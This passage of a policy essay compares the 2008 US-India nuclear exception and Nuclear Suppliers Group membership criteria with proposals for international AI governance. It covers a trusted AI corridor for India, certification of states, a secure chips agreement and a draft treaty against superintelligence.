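In *U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2006), Rice told the House of Representatives that it could "either continue to isolate India or engage it on these issues." Burns said that foreign governments would get their first transparent view of India's nuclear programme, because most of its power reactors would come under permanent safeguards.

He overstated the change. Inspectors already had access to six of the 14 reactors that India offered for inspection, and they would still have no access to its military facilities. Burns acknowledged that India could build more reactors for its weapons programme, although he expected most new ones to be civilian.

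Permanence mattered to the Americans because a partial arrangement is worth much less if the state can withdraw from it. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements with the IAEA, under which they choose which facilities to open to inspection and can later withdraw them. Joseph said the United States would not accept such an agreement for India, and several other governments had also rejected the idea.

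Critics also worried that India would label civilian facilities as military to keep inspectors out. Saran answered that this would be illogical, because a facility outside safeguards could not receive foreign fuel or equipment. This restriction gave India a commercial reason to declare its civilian reactors, but no reason to declare facilities it wanted for weapons.

### Credit for a responsible record

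The supporters thought India deserved credit for not sharing its nuclear technology. Burns called it "a good steward of its own nuclear materials". Saran said that India had met the basic obligations of an NPT member from outside the treaty, while some members had helped other states acquire weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, pointed out in *Rethinking Nuclear Safeguards* (2006) that India had never joined the treaty and so had not broken it.

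They were judging India mainly by its record as an exporter. Its record as an importer was worse, because it had built its 1974 nuclear device with foreign supplies meant for peaceful purposes.

India's export record also helped supporters explain why other countries outside the NPT should not get the same terms. If being outside the treaty had been enough to qualify, North Korea could have asked for them too. In *Our Opportunity With India* (2006), Rice wrote that the agreement was "unique because India is unique", and cited India's democracy and 30 years of responsible behaviour. Burns said the United States had told Pakistan, a friendly country, that its proliferation problems ruled out a similar deal.

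The deal left vague how much recognition India received, probably to everyone's advantage. Joseph insisted that the United States did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and ElBaradei wrote that the deal gave India no new status. But Singh told parliament, in *Suo-motu Statement by the Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh*, that the United States had implicitly acknowledged India's weapons programme.

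### Partnership and restraint

Supporters also hoped that India would show more restraint as a partner than it had as a target of restrictions. ElBaradei wrote that treating India, Pakistan and Israel as outsiders was "no longer a realistic method" of drawing them in. At an IAEA press conference in August 2008, he said he hoped the new partnership would lead all nuclear-armed states to stop testing and to stop producing material for weapons. Saran warned that India's support for export controls and other joint efforts would be hard to get if Indians felt unfairly treated. The US government had welcomed India's September 2005 vote at the IAEA on Iran's breaches of its obligations, and Joseph already saw that vote as a benefit.

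Nobody could know in advance whether such a hope would come true. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the deal "a simple bet" that India also saw the two countries as potential anchors of stability, according to the New York Sun's *Rice Defends Nuclear Deal With India, Urges Congress To Support*. An essay in Foreign Affairs conceded that Washington had perhaps given up too much too soon, but backed the deal because India could become a valuable security partner.

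A dozen nuclear experts wrote to ElBaradei that his support for the deal was "surprising and disappointing", because the deal broke existing trade rules and undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear arms (Arms Control Association, *Experts Challenge IAEA Head's Statements on U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal*, 2006). The Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA Secretary General elBaradei Supports Indian-US Nuclear Deal* observed that supporters tended to focus on relations with India, while opponents looked at nuclear weapons worldwide.

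Returning to the deal in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2023), Tellis concluded that the non-proliferation regime had survived it and that relations between the two countries had changed dramatically in diplomacy, defence and high technology. But the regime could have survived with some damage, and closer relations do not prove that India became more restrained.

Tellis wrote that the deal rested on a judgement that India's nuclear weapons did not threaten American interests, and that a stronger India would help to balance China. Restraint was not the main benefit he had in mind either. He even saw a compelling strategic reason to help India improve its nuclear deterrent, although the NPT forbids such help.

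Tellis also complained that the bargain was unfinished. India had not bought the American reactors it had promised to, largely because its liability law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. The 2008 exception had opened nuclear trade to India, but the United States still denied it many technologies only loosely connected to its weapons, including advanced computing. Tellis expected these export controls to limit cooperation on AI.

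### The argument in steps

Put together, the supporters' reasoning applies to any club with a powerful outsider:

1. The outsider will not accept the general rule at any price that members can offer or impose.
2. Withholding trade will not stop its programme, and members will see little of that programme while it stays outside.
3. It will accept narrower commitments, which make the world safer than no commitments.
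4. Its record suggests that it will keep them, and sets it apart from other states that might demand the same terms.
5. The gain is larger than the harm to the rule elsewhere.

Members should therefore negotiate an exception with that outsider.

The case for an exception depends mainly on its first premise, that the outsider would not accept the whole rule even after a better offer or more pressure. If it would, members who settle for less give away benefits they could have used to secure full acceptance. Comparing the exception with no agreement is then misleading, because a better agreement was available.

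Members also need to know why the outsider refuses. Saran said India would support eliminating nuclear weapons under a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which places the same obligations on all its parties. Favouring a treaty that is nowhere near completion is easy, so his statement does not show that India would have disarmed. Still, if an outsider mainly objects to unequal treatment, members may be able to change the rule for everyone instead of making an exception.

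### A trusted AI corridor for India

The closest proposal for AI also concerns India. Rudra Chaudhuri, vice president of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, published *Securing Access to Frontier AI* in May 2026. He calls for a Trusted AI Corridor, a set of protocols that would let American companies share their most capable models with India's government, businesses and other users. The immediate reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find serious flaws in widely used software. At the time, Anthropic had limited access to a few dozen American enterprises and one foreign body, the UK's AI Security Institute.

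Chaudhuri expects American allies such as Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia to get such models first. Many already have procedures for verified access to controlled technology, which officials could adapt for AI. India is not a treaty ally, and he recalls that waivers for jet engines and drones took enormous effort. He compares the task with the nuclear negotiations of 2005 to 2008, and thinks a push from the White House eventually moved the American bureaucracy in such cases.

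India's position in American export policy is also unusually unclear. The United States named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later gave it licence-free access to a range of military and dual-use technologies. Formal allies still generally get more access and faster decisions, according to Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits* (2026).

The January 2025 chip rules capped India at 50,000 GPUs. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) reported in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* that an American chip executive calculated the cap would fall to roughly 17,000 for the next generation of chips. The Trump administration dropped these rules and now reviews licences case by case, without published criteria. India therefore has no clear standard to meet, which strengthens the case for a protocol of its own.

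Chaudhuri leaves it to governments and companies to negotiate what assurances India would give. The main American concern he describes is distillation, in which a developer uses an advanced model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. He names China and Russia as the countries to guard against. India could presumably promise to verify users, watch for bulk copying and stop access from passing to third countries. Chaudhuri expects that India may also have to adjust its regulations.

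In return, India wants lasting access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). After Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June, Krishnan said American officials had assured him that access, once given, would continue (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). India sought the same certainty about reactor fuel in 2006, when the United States offered to put its assurances in a bilateral agreement. According to Krishnan, American officials "mentioned" the AI assurance when India raised its concerns on the sidelines of the June Pax Silica summit.

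A few undisclosed Indian organisations received Mythos Preview without a corridor, through Anthropic's own programme, according to the Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The Indian government was still negotiating for Mythos in mid-July and was using substitutes with 60–70% of its capabilities (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026).

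India's bargaining power comes mainly from its market. Chaudhuri reports that Microsoft and Google invested more than US$30 billion there in eight months, and warns that New Delhi could make market access harder if American companies withheld their best models. He admits that India's alternatives are poor. Its own models are not yet good enough, and he thinks it would be close to reckless to use proprietary Chinese models in sensitive systems while India and China dispute a militarised border.

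The corridor covers only part of what an AI safety club would need. In the nuclear deal, India promised to protect technology and also opened more reactors to inspectors. Chaudhuri's proposal has no tests or limits for the models India itself builds, so a club would have to add them.

The first premise is also weaker here than it was in 2008. No club has offered India a binding AI safety rule, so India has not refused one. India depends on American companies for the most capable models, so it might accept quite demanding terms.

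### Does the argument cover China?

China differs from India on most of the points that made the nuclear exception possible.

| | India in nuclear trade, 2008 | India in AI, 2026 | China in AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own capability | Nuclear weapons and reactors | No frontier models | Builds frontier systems |
| What it wants from abroad | Fuel, reactors and recognition | Frontier models and chips | Advanced chips |
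| Relations with the United States | New strategic partner | Partner, but not a treaty ally | Main rival |
| Main fear about supplying it | Help for its weapons programme | Leaks to China or Russia | A stronger China |
| Binding general rule it has refused | The NPT | None yet | None yet |

The best argument for including China comes from ElBaradei, whose reasoning did not depend on friendship. In 2008 he said talks on nuclear weapons had to be "universal and inclusive", and he wanted Pakistan and Israel involved as well as India, though he thought they would need different strategies. By the same reasoning, a club should care more about including a rival that builds frontier systems than a friendly country that does not.

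Withholding technology is also unlikely to keep China from building models comparable to Mythos. In May, Chaudhuri estimated that comparable Chinese models were seven to eighteen months behind. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the leading closed models on general benchmarks. No international agreement lets foreign evaluators inspect Chinese developers, so even limited inspection would be an improvement. The United States already bargains separately with China. Just Security reports that President Trump took the head of the chip company Nvidia to a 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping to arrange for China to get more American chips. American negotiators could ask for safety commitments in exchange.

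However, much of the case for India's exception applied only to India. American officials relied on its record and its democracy, and Tellis valued it as a counterweight to China. Those reasons do not support sending more chips to China, which would strengthen the country the United States wanted to balance.

An exception also needs a sponsor as determined as the United States was for India, and it is hard to see which member of a Western-led club would sponsor China. China might not want special terms. It has founded its own AI organisation, and could object to discrimination as Singh did.

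These objections are strongest against giving China chips and models. An exchange in which each side admits the other's evaluators and shares warnings about dangerous incidents would add much less to China's capability and require less trust, so the objections to it are weaker. China did not sign the Paris Declaration, but the declaration gave signatories almost nothing exclusive, so this does not show that China would refuse such an exchange, or even a binding general rule.

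## The case for one set of criteria open to every outsider

Members could publish conditions and admit any state that meets them, even one that cannot accept the original rule, instead of making an exception for one named state. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on India's bid to join, Krepon (2016), in *Club Membership*, argued that a new member need not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as its actions supported the treaty's aims.

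Supporters of common criteria can agree with Burns and Rice that a powerful outsider will never accept the original rule, but they object that an exception for one state gives every other outsider a grievance and no way to earn the same treatment. Between 2011 and 2016, two analysts and a diplomat drafted conditions for India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states that never joined the NPT.

### Goldschmidt's fourteen conditions

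Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published his list as the Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011). He thought the 2008 exception had already done its damage, but that the NSG could repair some of it by setting conditions for membership. A state outside the NPT would have to:

- accept the NPT's duties not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, to export only under safeguards and to negotiate on disarmament
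- offer the IAEA every new facility outside existing military sites, ratify an Additional Protocol, and not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement
- sell controlled items only to non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, enforce the NSG's guidelines in law, share information about suspicious exports it had refused, and follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's export rules
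- sign and ratify the test-ban treaty, with ratification taking effect once the United States and China had ratified, and refrain from testing in the meantime
- carry out UN resolutions on proliferation and terrorism, and join two conventions on nuclear security and nuclear terrorism
- support talks on ending production of material for weapons, with the aim of finishing within five years.

None of the three states would have met the criteria in 2011. India and Pakistan had not signed the test-ban treaty, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. Neither Pakistan nor Israel had an Additional Protocol, and India's did not enter into force until 2014. India had also kept the right to decide which future reactors were civilian. Goldschmidt acknowledged that his condition on new facilities went beyond what India had agreed to, but did not consider it a "non-starter".

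He wanted applicants to accept roughly what the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had accepted. He conceded that some NSG members might not meet every condition, but he thought the list was still fair because an applicant outside the NPT would escape comprehensive safeguards.

A public list of criteria also lets an outsider make progress toward meeting them. India met one more of Goldschmidt's conditions in 2016 by joining the missile regime, as SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records.

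### The 2016 Carnegie proposal

Since 1997 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had published "factors" for membership, including NPT membership and effective export controls, without requiring applicants to satisfy any particular one. In *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, Hibbs (2016) proposed adding benchmarks, which members could make as strict or flexible as they liked. An applicant that fell short could volunteer commitments to bring it closer to meeting them. If members thought an unmet factor was essential and could not agree on a substitute, the applicant would stay out.

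Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested these possible benchmarks:

- no testing or deployment of new nuclear weapons
- a record of cooperating with IAEA safeguards
- restraint in exporting goods for weapons of mass destruction and missiles
- support for the UN resolution that requires states to control such exports
- prosecution of people who break export laws
- cooperation in conventions on nuclear energy and nuclear security.

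Members might also require a legally binding commitment to the three NPT duties on Goldschmidt's list. APLN's *Challenges and Opportunities for Extending NPT-Related Commitments to the Non-NPT States* (2020) later suggested that a protocol to the NPT or a separate treaty could create such commitments.

Hibbs did not grade the three states. If members had applied the benchmark on new weapons strictly, India and Pakistan would both have failed, because both were developing more advanced weapons. The black-market network that supplied nuclear technology from Pakistan until 2003 would also have counted against it. India had a better export record and might have passed a lenient test, although Hibbs described its Additional Protocol as extremely limited. Israel had formally told the NSG that it followed the guidelines, but it discloses so little about its nuclear programme that members could hardly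 have judged its weapons.

Hibbs opposed deciding on applicants case by case because members would then argue about matters unrelated to nuclear exports, and powerful states could pressure individual governments. He also rejected judging applicants by their form of government or alliances, pointing out that the Soviet Union had been a founding member. Rice had relied partly on India's democracy, so her case for India would have been weaker under his approach.

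The NSG had included a state outside the NPT before. France helped found the group in 1975 but joined the treaty only in 1992. Hibbs and Dalton recalled in a 2012 Carnegie article that France gave up its plan to sell Pakistan a plutonium separation plant after joining the NSG. They also warned that India, once a member, could use the consensus rule to block stricter controls.

### Grossi's nine commitments

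Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had just chaired the NSG, circulated a draft on 6 December 2016 and asked for comments within six days (Davenport 2017, *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms*). The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduces all nine of the draft's commitments. The table compares them with each state's position at the time.

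| Commitment | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly separate civilian from other facilities | Had a plan, which critics disputed | No overall plan | No overall plan |
| Declare all civilian facilities to the IAEA | Yes, by its own classification | No full declaration | No full declaration |
| Accept safeguards on all declared civilian facilities | Yes | Only on individual facilities | Only on individual facilities |
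| Bring an Additional Protocol into force for them | Yes, a limited one | No | No |
| Keep imported items out of uninspected facilities | Had promised this for safeguarded imports | Would need a general promise | Would need a general promise |
| Not conduct nuclear tests | Voluntary moratorium | Voluntary moratorium | Had signed the test-ban treaty |
| Describe its plans for supporting the test-ban treaty | Could do so without signing | Could do so without signing | Had signed |
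| Support disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy | Could easily agree | Could easily agree | Could easily agree |
| Not stand in the way of another applicant outside the NPT | New promise | New promise | New promise |

India could have passed by submitting little more than a letter. Pakistan would have failed at first, but could have passed by negotiating new agreements with the IAEA. Israel had not applied. Even the separation plan would have been awkward for it, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and so could hardly declare which facilities were military.

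India's result also depended on which member assessed it. Eighteen experts had written to Grossi in June that India's separation plan was "not credible" and that its Additional Protocol was far weaker than those of the recognised nuclear-weapon states (Arms Control Association, *Experts Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group Not to Bend the Rules*, 2016). India would have passed if a member checked only that it had a plan, but might have failed if the member checked whether the plan worked.

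The penalty for a nuclear test was weak. Members would consult and could then suspend trade or end the offender's membership, but neither step was automatic. According to the Arms Control Association, India had just accepted a stricter arrangement with Japan, under which a test would automatically suspend cooperation. Grossi could therefore have asked for a stricter penalty of a kind India had already accepted.

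### Why the order matters

The United States had endorsed India's membership in 2010, six years before Grossi wrote his draft. In the weeks before the June 2016 meeting, it rejected other members' proposals for common criteria, according to the Arms Control Association. By the time members seriously discussed criteria, everyone knew that Washington wanted to admit India and knew what India had already promised.

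Critics complained that the draft had been written to suit India. The Arms Control Association found that it contained no non-proliferation commitments beyond those India had made in 2008. Pakistan's foreign ministry, which had seen only press reports of the draft, called the terms "clearly discriminatory". Pakistan would also have gained less from meeting the criteria, because it would still have needed a separate trade exception, like the one India already had, before it could buy reactors from other members.

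The treatment of the test-ban treaty supports the complaint. Several members had wanted to make signing it a criterion, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016), but under the December draft, applicants would only have to describe their plans. This does not prove that Grossi set out to favour India, since he needed wording that all 48 governments, including the United States, could accept.

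China, which wanted common rules settled first, insisted that any formula be "non-discriminatory", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016). Settling the rules first is right in principle, but it also suited China, which was backing Pakistan. Under a consensus rule, a government that insists on criteria first can delay an applicant indefinitely by never agreeing to any.

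A club can avoid much of this trouble by putting the criteria in its founding agreement, before anyone applies. If they are drafted later, an author who knows the applicant can make them stricter as easily as more lenient. Goldschmidt also wrote with India in mind, and set at least one condition stricter than what India had agreed to. A list may have been tailored if the favoured applicant would not have to change anything to meet it, or if the members do not meet the conditions themselves. Grossi's draft would require little or no change from the applicant it favours, and some members might not meet Goldschmidt's conditions.

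### Certifying states instead of companies

No AI safety club exists yet, so its founders could still write the criteria first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes jurisdictional certification, a system that would suit this approach. A new International AI Organization would certify states for how well they regulate AI, and leave each state to regulate individual companies.

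The system would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards.
2. Each state writes them into its own law and enforces them through its own regulator.
3. The organisation audits the law and the regulator, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Other states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips and models to them.

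In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a state would issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the developer would have to submit its plans before training. The second would cover the companies that train such models, and the third data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

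Trade limits depend on governments being willing to impose them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a state should have to write the limits into its own law before it can be certified. The limits would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly state would have to change its law. But if one large market left the arrangement, others might follow.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which shows that governments will change their laws to pass an outside review. However,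 Trager and colleagues caution that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

Common criteria may also have a legal advantage. World trade rules allow restrictions for safety as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. A club could more easily defend a published test that applies to everyone than a ban on one named rival, though governments can also invoke national security.

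Certification would cover only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI rules often exclude defence and security systems, and that governments often do not publish the rules for those systems. A certified state could therefore build a dangerous military model without breaking its commitments.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

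*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main proposals, including jurisdictional certification, and drafts provisions for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would examine each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used.

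The review also shows that these provisions are hard to turn into pass-or-fail criteria. The proposals it covers set their first threshold at between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires. The tests are also immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A club can therefore require a state to test its models and act on the results, but it cannot yet require proof that the models are safe.

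Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would need both the United States and China as parties. Trager and colleagues would let a smaller group start and expand later, so entry criteria matter more in their system.

### A specimen list, tried on India and China

The sample below combines these two proposals with lessons from the NSG. The requests for testing and incident reports also appear in the Call for Control that Finland's president published in September. How members would check each criterion is a separate, harder problem.

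| Criterion | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator can stop the training or release of any model above a threshold that members revise every year | Would probably need a new law, but has no frontier developer to oppose it | Has the capacity, but would have to use it against its leading companies |
| A public evaluator tests these models before release | Little to test yet | Had no official safety institute in early 2025, though five bodies shared the work |
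| The government warns members about serious incidents | Easy to promise | Would have to tell rivals about failures |
| Large data centres report their chips and identify their customers | Substantial work, as foreign companies are building there | Would reveal how much advanced hardware it has |
| Developers protect model weights, and do not publish those of models that fail safety tests | Matters mainly for foreign models hosted there | Would constrain companies that publish their weights |
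| The state does not pass restricted chips or models to uncertified states | Close to what Washington already wants | Could cut off partners in the Shanghai organisation |
| The government states which military systems are exempt, and exempts no model offered to the public | Few obvious candidates yet | Sensitive, because it would outline military work |
| A certified state cannot block a later applicant that meets the criteria | Would have to accept Pakistan | Would have to accept the United States |

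India could meet the criteria fairly easily because several of them would barely apply to it. The club would have to reassess India once an Indian company trained a frontier model. Otherwise, India could receive chips based on rules it had never used. China would have to change much more, and some of the changes would require sacrifices.

The criteria are not unfair just because some countries would find them harder to meet, but China might reasonably suspect that those on model weights and onward supply were aimed at it. The founders, including the United States, could answer that suspicion by accepting the same limits. The limits would then also apply to French and American companies that publish model weights, and no member could supply an uncertified ally.

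### Would a major power sit the test?

A major power may refuse to let other governments assess it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear energy, and that rivals could use monitoring to learn industrial secrets.

Their design answers part of the objection. Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies, so foreign officials would mostly examine laws and enforcement. The most advanced AI states could also have reserved seats on the organisation's board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA. Major powers already accept outside standards in other fields. China, for example, recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the international minimum, and its airlines need other countries to trust Chinese oversight in return.

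China's position on the NSG is also some evidence that it would accept common criteria. But China was already a member, and it is easier for a country to ask others to meet criteria than to meet them itself.

Reserved seats would help only if the outsider could use them before the standards were final. An outsider that helped write the standards would be less likely to reject them, but its involvement could also make them easier to meet. If the founders write the standards alone, they have to rely on the value of what they offer to persuade outsiders to join. That offer would be weaker with both the United States and China outside, because a certificate would not give access to either country's market, and the club could not withhold either country's models from states that failed to meet the standards.

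## The case for full membership or no access

A club could refuse special terms, giving every benefit to states that accept the whole safety rule and none to states that accept only part of it. Burns and Rice defended the exception for India by comparing it with having no agreement. Supporters of a strict club instead compare what an outsider would gain by joining with what it can get without joining.

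Suppose access to a club's chips and models is worth $10 billion a year to a state outside it, and following the safety rule in full would cost that state $6 billion. If the club gives outsiders nothing, the state gains $4 billion by joining. If the club instead offers outsiders 60% of the benefits for a few promises that cost $1 billion to keep, the state gains $5 billion by staying out. Existing members with similar costs are then worse off than the outside state and will probably ask for the same deal.

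An exception for one country may insult members that accepted the full rule. New Zealand, for example, complained of a double standard for India. The next holdout also learns that waiting can work, since India got its exception 16 years after the nuclear suppliers tightened their rule.

By the same calculation, a strict policy fails if full compliance would cost the outsider $12 billion. The outsider will stay out however firmly the club withholds its benefits, and members will lose any smaller commitments they could have obtained. American officials thought India was such a case. A strict club accepts losing some states this way because it expects to lose more among the others if it makes a concession to one.

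### Bringing a state in or keeping it behind

Governments exclude a state for two reasons that are easy to confuse. If they want it to accept a rule, they will lift the restriction once it does. If they want its technology to stay weaker than their own, they will keep the restriction even if it behaves well.

The same ban on chip sales can serve either aim, and the outsider's response depends on which one it thinks members have. It has a reason to comply if it expects compliance to end the ban, but if it expects the ban to continue anyway, it does better to spend the money on its own chip factories. Members who want to bring a state in therefore need to publish a condition it could realistically meet and promise to lift the ban once it does.

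The nuclear suppliers' 1992 condition passed this test in theory, because India could have bought reactors by giving up its weapons. Three proposals for AI vary widely in how well they pass it.

### Chips for certified states only

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Parties to the NPT may export nuclear material only to buyers that accept IAEA safeguards. Similarly, members of the chips agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency found compliant.

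To qualify, a state would need domestic rules that matched the agency's standards for the largest training runs. These might include risk assessments before training, protection of model weights and independent tests before release. The state would also have to track its advanced chips. A state that did not qualify could not build up a large stock of these chips, but members would reassess it if it later complied.

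Belfield's design resembles the certification system of Trager and colleagues, but he starts from export controls that already exist. The United States introduced them in October 2022, mainly to limit China's ability to buy or build high-end AI chips, and some allies joined later. He would strengthen them in stages:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six large companies would be enough to start.
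2. Each company in the supply chain takes responsibility for the chips it holds, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location or switch it off remotely.
4. Members use the system to withhold chips from states outside the agency.

He has several reasons for choosing chips. A country cannot stockpile them for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restriction would also be narrow, covering fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

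Members would have a selfish reason to keep denying chips to non-members. A country that bought chips without regulating their use could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Its developers would undercut companies that paid for safety, and its models could harm the states that had supplied the chips.

Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. Restrictions encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, though he notes that existing controls already do this, and in 2024 he considered the leakage small. Whether it is still small depends on how well denial works in practice. His agreement would also divide the world into states allowed to hold dangerous technology and states that are not, as critics say the NPT does. He expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this, and his only real answer is that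 they would have the chance to qualify.

The last objection Belfield considers is that China would see the agreement as hostile. He replies that it would be less hostile than the present controls, because China could regain access by giving verifiable assurances. But he also expects the new agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fears of espionage. China could then hardly qualify for chips, since only participants in the agency would be eligible. Belfield's rule is meant to bring states in, but it would keep China behind unless the agency accepted Chinese membership.

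Belfield would deny a rival chips but still give it some information, because a frightened rival is dangerous. He worries that a rival with no hope of winning a race against a purely American project would have to submit, bargain or threaten, and that its threats could extend to cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. In a related proposal for a joint American and allied AI project, he says that letting an adversary participate would pose an unacceptable risk of theft, but that the project could still show adversaries edited test results and accept monitoring like that in arms control treaties.

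### An agreement that covers non-members too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published a much stricter design in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign it.

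Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than developers were already using for some leading models in 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Parties would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that such systems were safe.

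Scher and colleagues want every country included because they estimate that, if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it. Although the world has lived with those exceptions, they believe it might not survive one superintelligence, so they allow no exceptions.

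The draft would treat members and non-members very differently:

| | Parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Only if the governing council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Buying other advanced chips | No restriction under the export rules | Only with authorisation and tracking |
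| Renting AI chips in a member state | Allowed, under monitoring | Allowed, under monitoring, but members could ban it |

The restriction on other advanced chips covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the main processors in recent phones and laptops. Belfield, by contrast, wants ordinary chips to remain unrestricted.

The main incentive to join is the right to own and make AI chips without provoking a response from other states. Members might also offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on states that were still reluctant. The exclusion is clearly meant to bring states in, because any state that accepted the limits could have chips. But the offer is partly a threat, and its benefits are limited because members could run existing models and build specialised systems but could not compete to build better general ones.

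A state that joined the agreement might still have little say in it. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other states with significant power or particular influence over AI, but they set no entry criteria and leave seats to negotiation. Council decisions require consensus, so either founder could keep a third state out. The council could invite parties without seats to its discussions, but it could amend the agreement without their consent.

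India rejected the NPT as discriminatory for giving five states a privileged status, and it would have reason to object to a treaty that starts with two. A small council can act quickly, which matters when technology changes fast, but states are less likely to accept a strict rule if others can rewrite it for them. Founders who want full membership to be the only option could at least publish the conditions for a council seat.

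Even this draft allows for one unusual case. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it already does under the NPT. This would not weaken the rule, because Taiwan, unlike India in 2008, would accept it in full, even though it would not formally be a member.

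### Force against a nuclear-armed outsider

Parties could also act against a state that never joined. The draft encourages but does not oblige them to watch non-parties for dangerous AI work. If they found credible evidence that a state was building superintelligence, or was about to, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres.

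Scher and colleagues describe these measures as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members would first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it would have to end once the threat had passed. The state that acted would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review what had happened.

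The obvious objection is that an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the United States and China founded the agreement, the outsider might be Russia, India or Pakistan. It would not have promised to refrain from retaliation, and it might not believe that a foreign government was bombing its data centres only to protect humanity. The precedents in the draft do little to answer this objection. They include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm and the 2025 air strikes on Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The Security Council responded to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test with sanctions, which did not stop the country's nuclear programme.

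Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such actions could escalate, but argue that states will use force against a threat this serious whether or not a treaty mentions it, so clear rules could deter a reckless project and prevent misunderstandings. They also consider a superintelligence built by any non-signatory as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

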